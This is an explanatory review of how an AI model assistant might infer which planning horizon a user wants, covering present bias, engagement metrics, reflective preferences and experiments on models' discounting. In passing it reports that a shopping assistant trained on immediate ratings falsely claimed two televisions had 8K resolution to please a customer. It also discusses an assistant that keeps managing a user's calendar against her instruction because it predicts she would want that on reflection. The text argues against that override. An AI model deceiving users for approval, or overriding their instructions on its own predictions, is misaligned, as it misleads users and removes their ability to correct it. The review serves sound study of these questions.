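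Another approach is to restrict what her values could be. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) shows that standard economic assumptions, such as that payoffs rise with some quantity or rise at a decreasing rate, can narrow the range of possible discount factors. The paper applies this to Iowa farmers' choice of crops. Economic theory provides much less basis for assumptions about how she values a free evening compared with a study session.

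Inference can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that Google trained on 110 million trips to learn which routes travelers prefer. It improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. But most of what a traveler cares about in a route happens before arrival, so the choice of horizon hardly matters there. It matters much more for savings, study and health, where the good and bad effects of a decision can be years apart.

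For these decisions, the most useful evidence may be the difference between what a user plans and what she does. Abbring and colleagues recommend looking for preference reversals or a willingness to restrict one's own later choices. The assistant could ask the retraining user on Sunday what she wants to do on Thursday evening. If her weight of 0.5 comes from present bias, it applies equally to both options on Sunday, so she compares 30 with 50 and plans to study. She might also ask the assistant to refuse late cancellations, which would make little sense if she expected to still want to study on Thursday. If she instead values free evenings at 110, she will plan to take the evening off.

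Research on confirmation bias gives a similar reason for an assistant to do more than watch the user. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that, for one simple kind of bias, a biased user can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a different environment. They also show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by making an option fail repeatedly and seeing whether the user sticks with it. Their results do not cover time preference, and an assistant should not spoil a user's evenings to measure her discount factor, but it can ask her on Sunday, which is a much milder intervention.

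### When the evidence is time spent

Many online services learn from engagement, such as how long people stay or how many items they view. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can mislead even a platform that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of chips and wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

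In their model, each user has an impulsive side that reacts only to the current item and a far-sighted side that considers the whole visit. Each item is worth v to the far-sighted side for as long as it remains interested, and the time spent on an item costs W. After each item, its interest continues with probability q. Separately, each item has a probability p of triggering the impulse to take one more, whether or not the far-sighted side wants to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". If the user visits at all, the expected results are:

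Net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when she wants to be there, and the second covers the time when she stays only out of impulse. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give the following figures.

| Change to the content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
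| Holds her interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

A platform that sees visits lengthen from five items to eight can't tell from that number whether it has made her better or worse off. If it can change only p and keeps raising it to get longer visits, it ends up at the last row, where she gains nothing from visiting, and any further increase makes her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds generally when only moreishness changes, so a user's engagement can be at its highest just before she quits.

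The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often this happens. It also doesn't imply that all content that leaves people wanting more is bad, since some content appeals to both sides. But the same problem could affect an AI assistant that treats long conversations or frequent visits as a sign of success. Someone might chat for an hour because the help is good or because each reply ends with a tempting suggestion. In the model, the far-sighted side decides whether to visit, so whether a user comes back may be better evidence of her considered wishes than how long she stays.

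The law might eventually require companies to take this into account. Benthall and Shekman imagine a court case against a social media company that owes its users a duty of care and has harmed them with an addictive product. The company argues that engagement showed what its users wanted. Benthall and Shekman suggest that a court that drew on research into addiction and well-being could find that relying on engagement was negligent.

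### Past choices compared with written instructions

Because behavior is such ambiguous evidence, an assistant might rely instead on what users say. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether people's choices or their written instructions give an AI agent better guidance. Each of the 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. One agent received a participant's 13 choices and another received only the written instructions. Both used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The participants then made 13 new choices, and Ellis and Huang counted how many of these each agent had predicted. Participants had a reason to write clear instructions because their bonus could depend on the agents' decisions.

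The agent with past choices matched 74% of the new decisions, and the agent with written instructions matched 71%. The difference was statistically significant but small, given that an agent with no information about the participant matched 65%. Two past choices worked as well as the written instructions, provided the choices were not the easiest ones. Ellis and Huang found that much of the gap came from the difficulty of putting preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions based on a participant's choices, the match rate rose to 73%.

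Past choices had a larger advantage for people whose decisions departed more often from standard economic theory. The experiment looked for patterns like those the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. For example, someone may prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Both chances have been divided by four, so under standard theory the preference should not change. Participants who showed none of these patterns were about equally predictable from either source. Among those who showed all four that the experiment could detect, the advantage of past choices was about six percentage points larger. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe.

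Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one agent was more accurate, 56% chose it, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. An assistant therefore can't rely on users to know whether to describe their preferences or let it learn them from their history.

The experiment tested choices under risk, not choices over time, so it does not show that past behavior is a better guide to someone's horizon. There is also reason to doubt that the result would carry over, because Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched the participant's later choice. By that standard, the best agent for a present-biased user would cancel her Thursday study session whenever she would have canceled it herself. They name present bias as a subject for future research and note that a person's true preferences may be unclear when statements and choices differ.

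When a user's past choices conflict with their written instructions, which one an assistant follows may depend on the model. Ellis and Huang looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. When given both, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. If the same held for decisions over time, a user who wrote "plan for the long term" but usually spent her money at once might get different plans from the two models.

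### Which of her horizons to serve

Even with better data, an observer has to judge what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate a person into a set of values and a "planner", the process that turns those values into actions. They show that if an observer assumes nothing about the planner, any set of values fits any behavior. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because one of the simplest is that the person looks only one step ahead and wants exactly what she does at every moment. On that view, the retraining user has a horizon of a single evening and has never made a mistake. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be, and conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions that the data can't supply.

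An assistant can still infer useful patterns in a user's behavior. If it learns that the retraining user cancels about three-quarters of her Thursday sessions, it can avoid scheduling anything important then, or warn her that her exam plan is unrealistic. It can do either without deciding whether she cancels because of present bias or because she loves her free evenings.

Even if the assistant solved the identification problem and knew that she has present bias, with a free evening worth 60 and studying worth 100, it would not know which of her wishes to act on. It could predict only that she will plan on Sunday to study and want the evening off on Thursday. In the studies above, the choice between those wishes follows from the definition of success. Evans and colleagues ignore delay when they define an agent's preferences, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat the far-sighted side's preferences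 as the user's real ones, so an assistant would do better by either standard if it followed Sunday's plan. It would do better on Ellis and Huang's match rate if it followed Thursday's choice. A developer who trains an assistant on one of these measures has already chosen between her two horizons, probably without asking her.

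## The horizon the user would endorse on reflection

An assistant could try to resolve the conflict between Sunday's plan and Thursday's choice by working out which one the user would stand by on reflection. On this proposal, it should plan over her reflective horizon, the one she would choose if she were informed and calm and had enough time to think. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses a similar test.

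The three conditions deal with different problems. When the retraining user draws up a twelve-month budget, she may be calm but not know about the tax bill in month 14. On a Thursday evening, she may know exactly how far a missed study session will set her back in her studies but be too tired to care. Someone who writes "ten years" on a form may be calm and well informed but have given the question only two seconds' thought. A user who learned that she was seriously ill might sensibly shorten her horizon, so an assistant following this proposal wouldn't always favor the longest horizon it can defend.

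The proposal is ambiguous for someone who often breaks her plans. A perfectly calm version of the retraining user would study every Thursday, so an assistant could build her exam schedule on the assumption that she will. But that calm version would also know that the real user cancels about three-quarters of her Thursday sessions, and might advise her to study on Saturday mornings instead. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton takes the approach based on advice, defining a person's good as what an idealised version of her would want her actual self to want. This reading suits an assistant better because an assistant has to plan around what the user will actually do.

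### How far ahead, and how much thought

Reflection is distinct from a long horizon, though the two are easy to confuse because people who stop to think often end up caring more about later years. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano separates them with the phrase "short-term preferences-on-reflection", where "short-term" means the preference is about the near future and "on reflection" refers to how much thought is behind it. A preference can be short-term or long-term, and held with or without reflection, which gives four combinations.

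| | Little thought | Much thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Near future** | She wants tonight's study session canceled because she is tired | After checking this month's deadlines, she wants tonight's session moved to Saturday |
| **Distant future** | She remarks that she would like to retire at 50 | After going through her savings and her family's medical history, she decides to work part-time from 60 |

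The short-term preferences Christiano has in mind are about the near future but already take later consequences into account, so an assistant serving them wouldn't bring the user candy and ignore her health. Similarly, a chess player who thinks for half an hour is still choosing only her next move, but she considers positions many moves later that her first instinct would miss. The assistant plans only a short way ahead, and values the user's position at the end of its plan as she would after thinking. If the retraining user decides to keep $2,400 for month 13, the assistant has to make sure the money is there, but it doesn't have to plan how she will spend it.

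Christiano also points out that a user may want an assistant to gather resources whose use she cannot yet judge. The retraining user may not know whether employers will ask for references from her tutors, but she would probably be glad of a reminder to collect them before the course ends. On reflection, she wants to be in a good position later, and the assistant knows more than she does about how to get there. Almost anything could turn out to be useful, so the assistant has a lot of room to interpret that wish. Her general wish to be well prepared doesn't authorise the assistant to spend her money on preparations.

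A more serious problem arises when the user's instruction conflicts with what the assistant thinks she would want on reflection. Suppose she tells it to stop managing her calendar, and it predicts that on reflection she would want it to continue. If it acts on the prediction, it disobeys her. Christiano expects a well-calibrated assistant to be right on average in such cases, but accepts that developers may still want to keep assistants open to correction for robustness. That precaution seems right, because if the prediction is wrong, her instruction may be the only way to correct it.

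### Whether reflection removes the preference for the near

If careful thought always led people to care equally about every part of their lives, an assistant could skip asking users what horizon they would endorse on reflection and plan for their whole lives, discounting only for uncertainty. Several philosophers have defended roughly this standard, known as temporal neutrality.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick argued against pure time preference, which is caring more about one moment of one's life than another only because of when it occurs. He accepted discounting for risk, since a present good may be more certain than a future one. He also allowed that later years may matter more if the person will then have greater means or capacity for happiness.

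John Rawls adopted the same principle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that a person's good depends on the plan of life she would choose if she knew all the relevant facts and had carefully considered the consequences. He thought people should stop deliberating when finding a better plan would no longer be worth the time and effort. An assistant that follows this advice would spend far more time discussing a pension than a dinner menu.

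In *Time Biases* (2018), Meghan Sullivan gives two main arguments for neutrality. The first is that people who favor the near future can expect their lives to go worse overall, because they keep giving up larger later goods for smaller earlier ones. The second is that it is arbitrary to care about how soon something happens, and a rational person's preferences should not depend on arbitrary differences. Sullivan applies similar reasoning to the past and rejects the common preference for a pain to be in the past rather than the future.

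In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, such as memories, intentions and character traits that carry over from one time to another. These connections usually weaken over long periods. Parfit holds that a person may rationally care less about her further future to the extent that the connections weaken, which is a reason to discount the future that does not rest on time itself.

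These views can lead to different advice about whether to take $20,000 now or $100,000 in ten years. Suppose the later payment has a 5% chance of falling through each year, and the user has no present bias after reflection. In the table, psychological connection weakens by a fixed percentage each year, which is a simplification.

| What she discounts for after reflection | Yearly discount factor | Worth today of $100,000 in ten years | Choice |
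|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 0.95 | about $59,900 | wait |
| Risk, and connection that weakens by 3% a year | about 0.92 | about $44,200 | wait |
| Risk, and connection that weakens by 11% a year | about 0.85 | about $18,700 | $20,000 now |

Parfit's argument does little to support present bias. The user is almost as closely connected to the person she will be tomorrow as to the person she is today, so the weakening of that connection over time can't justify a present-bias factor (β) of 0.6. Parfit also doubts that people may freely neglect their later selves. He describes a boy who starts smoking even though he knows he may suffer for it fifty years later, because he hardly cares, and argues that we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. An assistant that accepted Parfit's view might still warn the boy, partly for the sake of a future self he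 does not yet identify with.

Another assumption is that a rational person who discounts must do so exponentially, at a constant rate. Craig Callender argues in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021) that the usual defenses of this standard fail. Risk alone can make a constant rate wrong. Suppose the user doesn't know whether the organisation that owes her money has a 1% or a 40% chance of failing each year, and considers both equally likely. The first year of waiting reduces the chance of payment by about 20%, but the tenth reduces it by only about 1.4%, because an organisation that has lasted nine years almost certainly has the 1% risk. If an assistant treated her falling discount rate as an error and replaced it with a constant one, its advice would get worse.

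How much this dispute matters to an assistant depends on what "on reflection" means. It could mean what this user would choose after careful thought, and she might still care more about the next ten years than the ten after that. Or it could mean what a fully rational person would choose in her place. On the second meaning, if Sidgwick and Sullivan are right, every user has the same lifelong horizon, and the assistant can apply it without consulting her. Such an assistant would be hard to distinguish from one that applied its own horizon. The first meaning better fits the aim of serving a particular person, but it requires evidence about what people choose when they have time to think.

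### What people choose when they decide in advance

Some people will pay money, or give up access to their own, to hold themselves to a longer horizon. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients, and a month later offered 710 of them, chosen at random, a new savings account. Clients who opened it could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, except in emergencies such as illness. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only added feature.

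Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 opened it. After twelve months, average savings at the bank had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account, including those who turned it down, than in the control group. Because balances were small to begin with, this came to 411 pesos, or about $8. Ashraf and colleagues also sent marketers to give a third group the same talk about saving without offering the account, to separate the effect of the account from that of the visit.

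Clients in the survey had chosen between 200 pesos now and 300 in a month, and then between 200 in six months and 300 in seven. About 27.5% were more patient about the later pair, the pattern expected from present bias. Women who showed it were more likely to open the account. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant. But 19.8% were less patient about the later pair. Ashraf and colleagues think these answers were mostly noise, and some of the answers that looked like present bias probably were too. An assistant should therefore not diagnose present bias from a single pair of questions.

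About 72% of the clients who received the offer did not take it up. Some may have had no trouble saving, some may have wanted the money within reach in case they needed it, and others may have naively expected to save without help. Some might also have been too optimistic about their future income, and looking at past bank statements would help them more than a locked account. So when a user refuses to bind herself, an assistant can't assume either that she is making a mistake or that she has no reason to worry about her later choices.

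The clients who accepted did not aim very far ahead either. Of these clients, 47% were saving for a celebration such as Christmas, a birthday or a local festival, which was the most common goal, and 20% were saving for education. Many wanted protection from spending the money this week, but they were planning over months. This is evidence that they did not endorse their present bias, but it is little evidence about whether they would have endorsed the neutrality that Sidgwick recommends.

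Commitment can also go wrong. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* summarises a later trial in the Philippines, in which 27% of people took up an account that required regular instalments and 42% took up one that restricted withdrawals. The research paper, also called *When Commitment Fails*, suggests that people who were only partly aware of their self-control problems chose weak commitments and then defaulted. Those who were fully aware were more cautious about committing but better at choosing a contract they could keep. An assistant that offers a user a way to bind herself should therefore ask how she has done with similar promises before, and be even more careful if she wants to bind herself for life.

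People are much more likely to accept a commitment that costs them nothing today. Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi's *Save More Tomorrow* describes a retirement plan in which employees agree in advance to save part of their future pay raises. At the first company to use it, 78% of employees offered the plan joined, and 80% of those who joined stayed through the fourth raise. Participants' average saving rate rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay in 40 months. The company did not assign employees to the plan at random, so some of the increase might have happened without it.

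The high share of employees who stayed is weaker evidence of endorsement than it looks. Benartzi and Thaler (2013), in *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis*, explain that employees remain in the plan until they reach a preset limit or opt out, which "uses inertia to keep people in the system". They also note that take-home pay never falls, because each increase in saving comes out of a raise. An employee who stays for four years may be glad of the plan, or may not have thought about it since joining. Joining is better evidence of what employees thought about their future, because it required them to act.

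Another weakness of savings studies is that people can borrow money and don't have to spend it when they receive it. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, therefore studied work, which people can't borrow or store in the same way. Participants divided tedious tasks between an earlier and a later date, first in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. Choices about money in a companion study were almost consistent over time, but choices about work showed considerably more present bias, as people put off tasks they had planned to do sooner.

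Reddinger (2025) used a similar design, in which workers divided about thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks. They made some choices two days before the workday and others when the work was about to start. Workers showed far more present bias when their choice was certain to take effect. If that result holds generally, an assistant that asks a user "Would you study tonight if you had the choice?" may underestimate how often she will cancel when she really can.

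These experiments compared choices made in advance with choices made on the spot, so they didn't directly measure the horizon people would endorse on reflection. Someone choosing in advance is further from temptation but may still be uninformed, upset or rushed. The comparison also assumes that the earlier choice better reflects what the person really wants.

### Whether there is a considered view to find

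Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden reject that assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that many behavioral economists picture a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and think economists can recover what the inner agent wants by stripping away the errors. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden see no psychological basis for believing that such an agent exists. In one of their examples, someone in a cafeteria takes whichever of two desserts, cake or fruit, is displayed more prominently. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, this person might still want the cake more when they see it at the front. There would then be no error to correct, and no answer to which dessert they "really" prefer.

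A planning horizon may depend on presentation in the same way, as it did when Zimmerman and colleagues changed the answer options in their survey. The retraining user might calmly settle on a thirty-year plan if an assistant first showed her a forecast of her income at 70, but on a six-month plan if it started with her overdue rent. She would have reflected in either case, and neither answer would be a mistake.

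The objection has less force where the user lacks a fact. If she withdraws retirement money without knowing about the tax bill, she is making an error that the assistant can correct, and she can usually say at once whether the bill changes her mind. Reflection can therefore give her a reliable answer about whether a twelve-month plan should take account of month 14, but no definite answer about how much her seventies should weigh against her thirties. An assistant that assumed both questions had answers to discover would be overconfident about the second.

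People's considered views also change over time. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, imagines an AI adviser that helps a user live by her own values. The adviser has one model of the person she is and another of the person she wants to become, and it gives whatever advice it predicts will bring her closer to the second. But the person she wants to become may be only half worked out, contradictory or different next year. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold her to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" (her changing ideal, not a span of time) and accept whatever she says now.

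Suppose the retraining user decided in January that she wanted to be a nurse, and in June tells the assistant that she doesn't care about nursing any more. Lang gives three possible explanations. The assistant may have misunderstood her in January, or her values may have changed. Or she may still want to be a nurse but be giving up because the work is hard, and telling herself that she never wanted it much. An assistant that always holds her to her earlier goal will nag her about a career she no longer wants, while one that always follows her latest statement will help her abandon her plans whenever she has a bad week.

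Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together, each giving reasons to the other. The adviser asks the user what changed and points out where her words and behavior disagree. It asks for a fuller explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated than when it is small and has an obvious cause. If she feels she has betrayed herself, that would be evidence that she is giving in, while a sense of distance from the old goal would suggest a real change. If the adviser still can't tell, it leaves its models as they are until it learns more. It doesn't veto her decision. Lang places this role between flattering her and deciding for her.

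This partly answers the objection from Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, because it doesn't require the user to have a finished set of preferences inside her. Lang thinks deliberation can't settle some conflicts between values, so the user has to decide them herself, and an adviser can't predict her answer. But the proposal still favors the older goal, since the user has to justify leaving it. It also depends on her having the time and self-knowledge to take part. Lang acknowledges that people with little insight into themselves may need a different design, and that an adviser may influence the values it is trying to describe. If the assistant tells the user that she is someone who finishes what she starts, she may come to believe it whether or not it was true.

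### How an assistant could approximate reflection

An assistant can ask a user what she wants under somewhat better conditions for reflection, though it can't observe what she would think under ideal ones. When it asks her on Sunday about Thursday's study session, it could tell her any facts she seems to be missing, show her how her past plans compared with what she did, and ask what she wants it to do the next time she doesn't follow her plan. Reddinger's experiments suggest that even two days' distance can change a person's answer.

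A calm answer can be wrong too. On Sunday, the retraining user may forget how tired she is after a day of classes and commit to an unrealistic schedule. When she wants the evening off on Thursday, she may be responding to something her Sunday plan left out. The assistant could ask her again on Friday, when she remembers the tiredness but no longer feels it. If she says on both Sunday and Friday that she wants to keep the sessions, the assistant has better grounds for protecting them than either answer alone would give.

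Asking a user again after a plan has had time to work provides information that no amount of earlier thought could. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that does this for chatbot advice. It asks the user to rate an answer just after a conversation, then looks for a related email, such as a booking confirmation, and asks for a second rating. In a two-week trial with eight people, the extension recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Participants changed their rating of trust in the answer 40 times, lowering it 32 times.

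The trial was too small to show how often people revise their views. Of the five reported measures, only trust showed a statistically significant change, and it barely reached significance. Most of the recorded conversations were about homework. Two days may be enough to learn whether a homework answer was right, but not to judge advice about a pension. The interviews suggest that new information caused many of the revisions. One participant had relied on a chatbot's answer to tell colleagues confidently about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Gebreegziabher and colleagues present the later rating as a second judgment made under different conditions, not as the correct one.

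A developer who wants to treat the later judgment as the better one has to decide how much later it should be. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person, judging by her preferences at a final time T, still supports a course of events and would not prefer a readily available revision of it. It points out that this makes endorsement relative to a horizon. The retraining user may regret her decision in month 4, when she is short of money, approve of it in year 3, when she has a job she likes, and regret it again in year 15 if the profession has declined. An assistant that tries to find her proper horizon by asking whether she will endorse the plan later has to choose T first, which is much the same as choosing the horizon.

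The assistant will also have helped shape the user who later judges its plan. If it encourages her to be thrifty for ten years, she will be thrifty when she judges the results and will probably approve. Her approval still counts as evidence, since people often become grateful for habits they once resisted. But it would be better evidence if she had also accepted the plan at the start, knowing that it might change what she cared about.

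Developers can build the user's later judgment into training. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) define the user's real benefit as the discounted total of what happens after the conversation ends, over a horizon long enough for her to experience the results. A user who rates the conversation immediately has to predict these outcomes, so they argue that training on immediate ratings rewards a model for making her too optimistic. They instead simulate what the user does next and what comes of it, and show this to the evaluator before asking for a rating. The simulation doesn't take its outcomes from the model's claims, so exaggerating doesn't raise the model's rating.

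The main test used a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products when the customer could not. As the assistant trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose but their real benefit fell below zero. In one example, this assistant told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution she needed, though neither did. An assistant trained on hindsight ratings truthfully said that none of the televisions had it.

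Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people. Each participant had a requirement to meet, chatted with one of the two assistants and decided whether to buy a product. Participants rated the assistant before learning whether the product met their requirement, and again afterward.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
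| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were similarly satisfied with the two assistants at the end of the conversation, and a difference appeared only once they knew the outcome. This is good evidence against relying on immediate ratings alone. The experiment used small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones, but the incentive to please the user before she knows the outcome does not depend on a model's size.

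The main weakness is that the hindsight in training was simulated. A larger language model played the customer, produced the outcome and gave the rating. This may work for a television, where the outcome is whether the screen has the right resolution, but it is much less clear that a language model can simulate how a woman of 60 will feel about having retrained at 35. Liang and colleagues say that long, multi-stage processes will need more adaptive forms of simulation. If the simulated older woman were always glad that she had saved, the assistant would learn to recommend saving, and it would be planning over the simulator's horizon rather than the one users would endorse on reflection.

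The experimenters also gave the participants their requirements, so participants could find out that an assistant had misled them about a product, but not that they had been wrong to want it. This kind of hindsight supplies missing facts but doesn't test whether a calmer or more patient person would have chosen a different goal.

Tests of whether a model serves long-term goals can assume in advance that the user would endorse the longer horizon on reflection. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with an immediate preference. A language model wrote the scenarios and was instructed to present the goal as the user's genuine objective and to give the AI adviser a matching aim. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model favors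 a passing wish over a long-term goal. But a model could do well by always favoring the longer horizon, even for a user who has thought it over and decided that the goal is no longer worth what she gives up for it.

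## When the assistant supplies its own horizon

When a user states no horizon and the assistant can't work out which one she would endorse on reflection, it uses its own. The developer may never have chosen this horizon, because it can emerge from the model's training text, the ratings people gave its replies and how the developer makes money.

### Where a model's horizon comes from

Language models first learn by predicting text that people have written, so they pick up how people write about saving and waiting. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to choose between small payments at different dates and then explain their answers. One replied that it had no use for money and had relied on "a model of common human decision-making". Models' accounts of their own workings are weak evidence, but this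 one is consistent with their having learned from human text.

People can write about patience differently from how they behave. Rios-Sialer and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to answer as a heroin-dependent patient. In an earlier study, real patients discounted the future about twice as steeply as other people. But when the model reasoned step by step in this role, it chose the later payment on 22 of 27 questions. In one answer, it gave the reason that waiting might help with recovery. It even chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that it drew on writing about addiction recovery, which emphasises self-control. Pension guides and self-help books also recommend patience, so a model trained on them could end up with a longer horizon than most of their readers.

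Developers then train the model on people's ratings of its replies, which can have the opposite effect. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about mixed signals from a romantic interest. The answer "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may be reasonable the first time. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the user from looking honestly at the situation, but people rating each reply on its own wouldn't penalise it. Training on the eventual outcome is difficult because the outcome comes late, after many replies, and developers can't easily tell which of them to reward.

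The way a developer makes money can reinforce a short time horizon. Anderson and colleagues point out that usage-based pricing and customer retention targets reward continued interaction, even when the user would be better off with less. They infer this from the incentives and don't measure how much pricing has changed any particular model.

A company can also plan far ahead without serving the user's interests. Denton and colleagues at Google describe how platforms moved their recommender systems from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value", which they mostly measured by whether people kept coming back. An assistant trained that way might plan to keep a user subscribed for the next five years and still neglect her savings.

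Denton and colleagues argue that training on in-the-moment ratings is too short-sighted because it treats what people prefer during a conversation as a reliable guide to what will benefit them. Their paper reviews existing research without adding an experiment. One year-long study they cite found that AI made cancer specialists more productive at first, but that their expertise gradually eroded. Ratings after each task could easily have captured the gains and missed the loss. Denton and colleagues accept that training is only one cause of such harms, and that researchers struggle to trace a long-term change in someone's life to a particular model behavior.

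They also concede that a longer view raises the problem of paternalism. What a person prefers now may conflict with what is good for her, and people and cultures disagree about what a good life is. They therefore don't want developers to replace immediate preferences with "a single fixed conception of long-term welfare". This limits what their argument can show. A developer that judged replies by users' lives five years later, instead of at the end of the conversation, would correct one default by imposing another. Training on hindsight ratings moves in that direction.

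### How patient models appear to be

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave several models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure impatience, with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. The answers give an estimate of k in Mazur's formula, V = A/(1 + kD), where D is the delay in days. A reward loses half its value at a delay of 1/k days.

| Who answered | k (per day) | Delay that halves a reward's value |
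|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, and versions of Gemini and Claude | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| People in the comparison group | 0.013 | about 77 days |
| Heroin-dependent patients | 0.025 | 40 days |

Every model had a k below 0.005, even when playing the heroin-dependent patient, so a reward had to be delayed by more than 200 days to lose half its value. On this measure, the models discounted the future between one-third and one-eighth as steeply as the comparison group.

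Rios-Sialer and colleagues got a very different result with a second method, which varied the later sum in each question to find the point at which the model changed its answer. The median k for Qwen3-4B was 0.018, which halves a reward's value in about 56 days, so the model looked less patient than people. It was even less patient when it reasoned before answering, and on one question it took $31 today over $620 in a week. Its switching points were also erratic. In the role of the patient, it took $47 today over a later $924 but waited for $925, though it gave nearly identical reasons for taking the $47 both times.

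A questionnaire about small sums also predicts little about choices between large ones. With a k of 0.0025, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 today and $100,000 in ten years about $9,900, so Qwen3-4B should take the earlier payment. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it that choice without stating a horizon, it chose the later payment 97% of the time. People are also more patient with large sums than with small ones, so the direction of the gap is unsurprising. But a developer who used the questionnaire to measure a model's patience would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how it advises on a pension.

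Very small sums produce some of the steepest discounting. In the experiment by Mazyaki and colleagues, the later option was always 20 cents in four weeks, while the sum available in one week fell from 20 cents to 13. The model that cited common human decision-making switched to waiting only when the earlier sum fell to 14 cents. At that discount rate, $100 due in a year would be worth less than $1 today.

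*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested whether models' choices follow any regular pattern of discounting. Someone who discounts consistently should choose the later payment more often as the extra money for waiting increases, and less often as the delay grows. When the later payments were roughly $25 to $85, most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

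So calling a model patient or impatient may be misleading, because it implies that the model applies one discount factor everywhere. The same assistant could plan over a short horizon for a phone contract and a long one for a mortgage, and the user would have no reason to expect the difference.

### Whether models respect a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested 30 models on the choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, giving each model 960 prompts. The prompts combined ten horizon settings, one of which was no horizon at all, with three later sums, eight descriptions of the situation, two orders for the options and two ways of labelling them. When the horizon was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The task was to choose the greatest benefit within the horizon, so choosing the later payment was an error.

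Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without reasoning first, made this error about half the time. At these horizons it nearly always chose whichever payment the prompt listed first, rather than weighing the two. The original Qwen3-4B erred more often as the horizon grew, choosing the ten-year payment 55% of the time with a one-year horizon, 82% with two years and 92% with five. It seems to have treated a longer horizon as a cue to pick the longer-term option, without accounting for when the money would arrive. The two versions are the same size but Alibaba trained them differently, which suggests that training choices can change how a model handles a horizon.

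Only frontier models avoided the error 95% to 100% of the time. They included Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's o3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini. The Claude models' choices switched abruptly at ten years, so Rios-Sialer and colleagues think these models passed by applying a fixed rule, "under ten years, take the early payment". But a model that compared the dates correctly would also switch at ten years, since that is when the later payment arrives. Moving that payment to year seven would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that compares dates would then switch at seven.

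The results at longer horizons give more reason for doubt. With horizons of 20 or 50 years, both payments arrive well before the end, yet the smaller Claude models' choices depended on the order of the options. GPT-5.4 chose the larger payment every time with a 10-year horizon but only 82% of the time with a 50-year one, although the extra 40 years don't make the larger payment less attractive.

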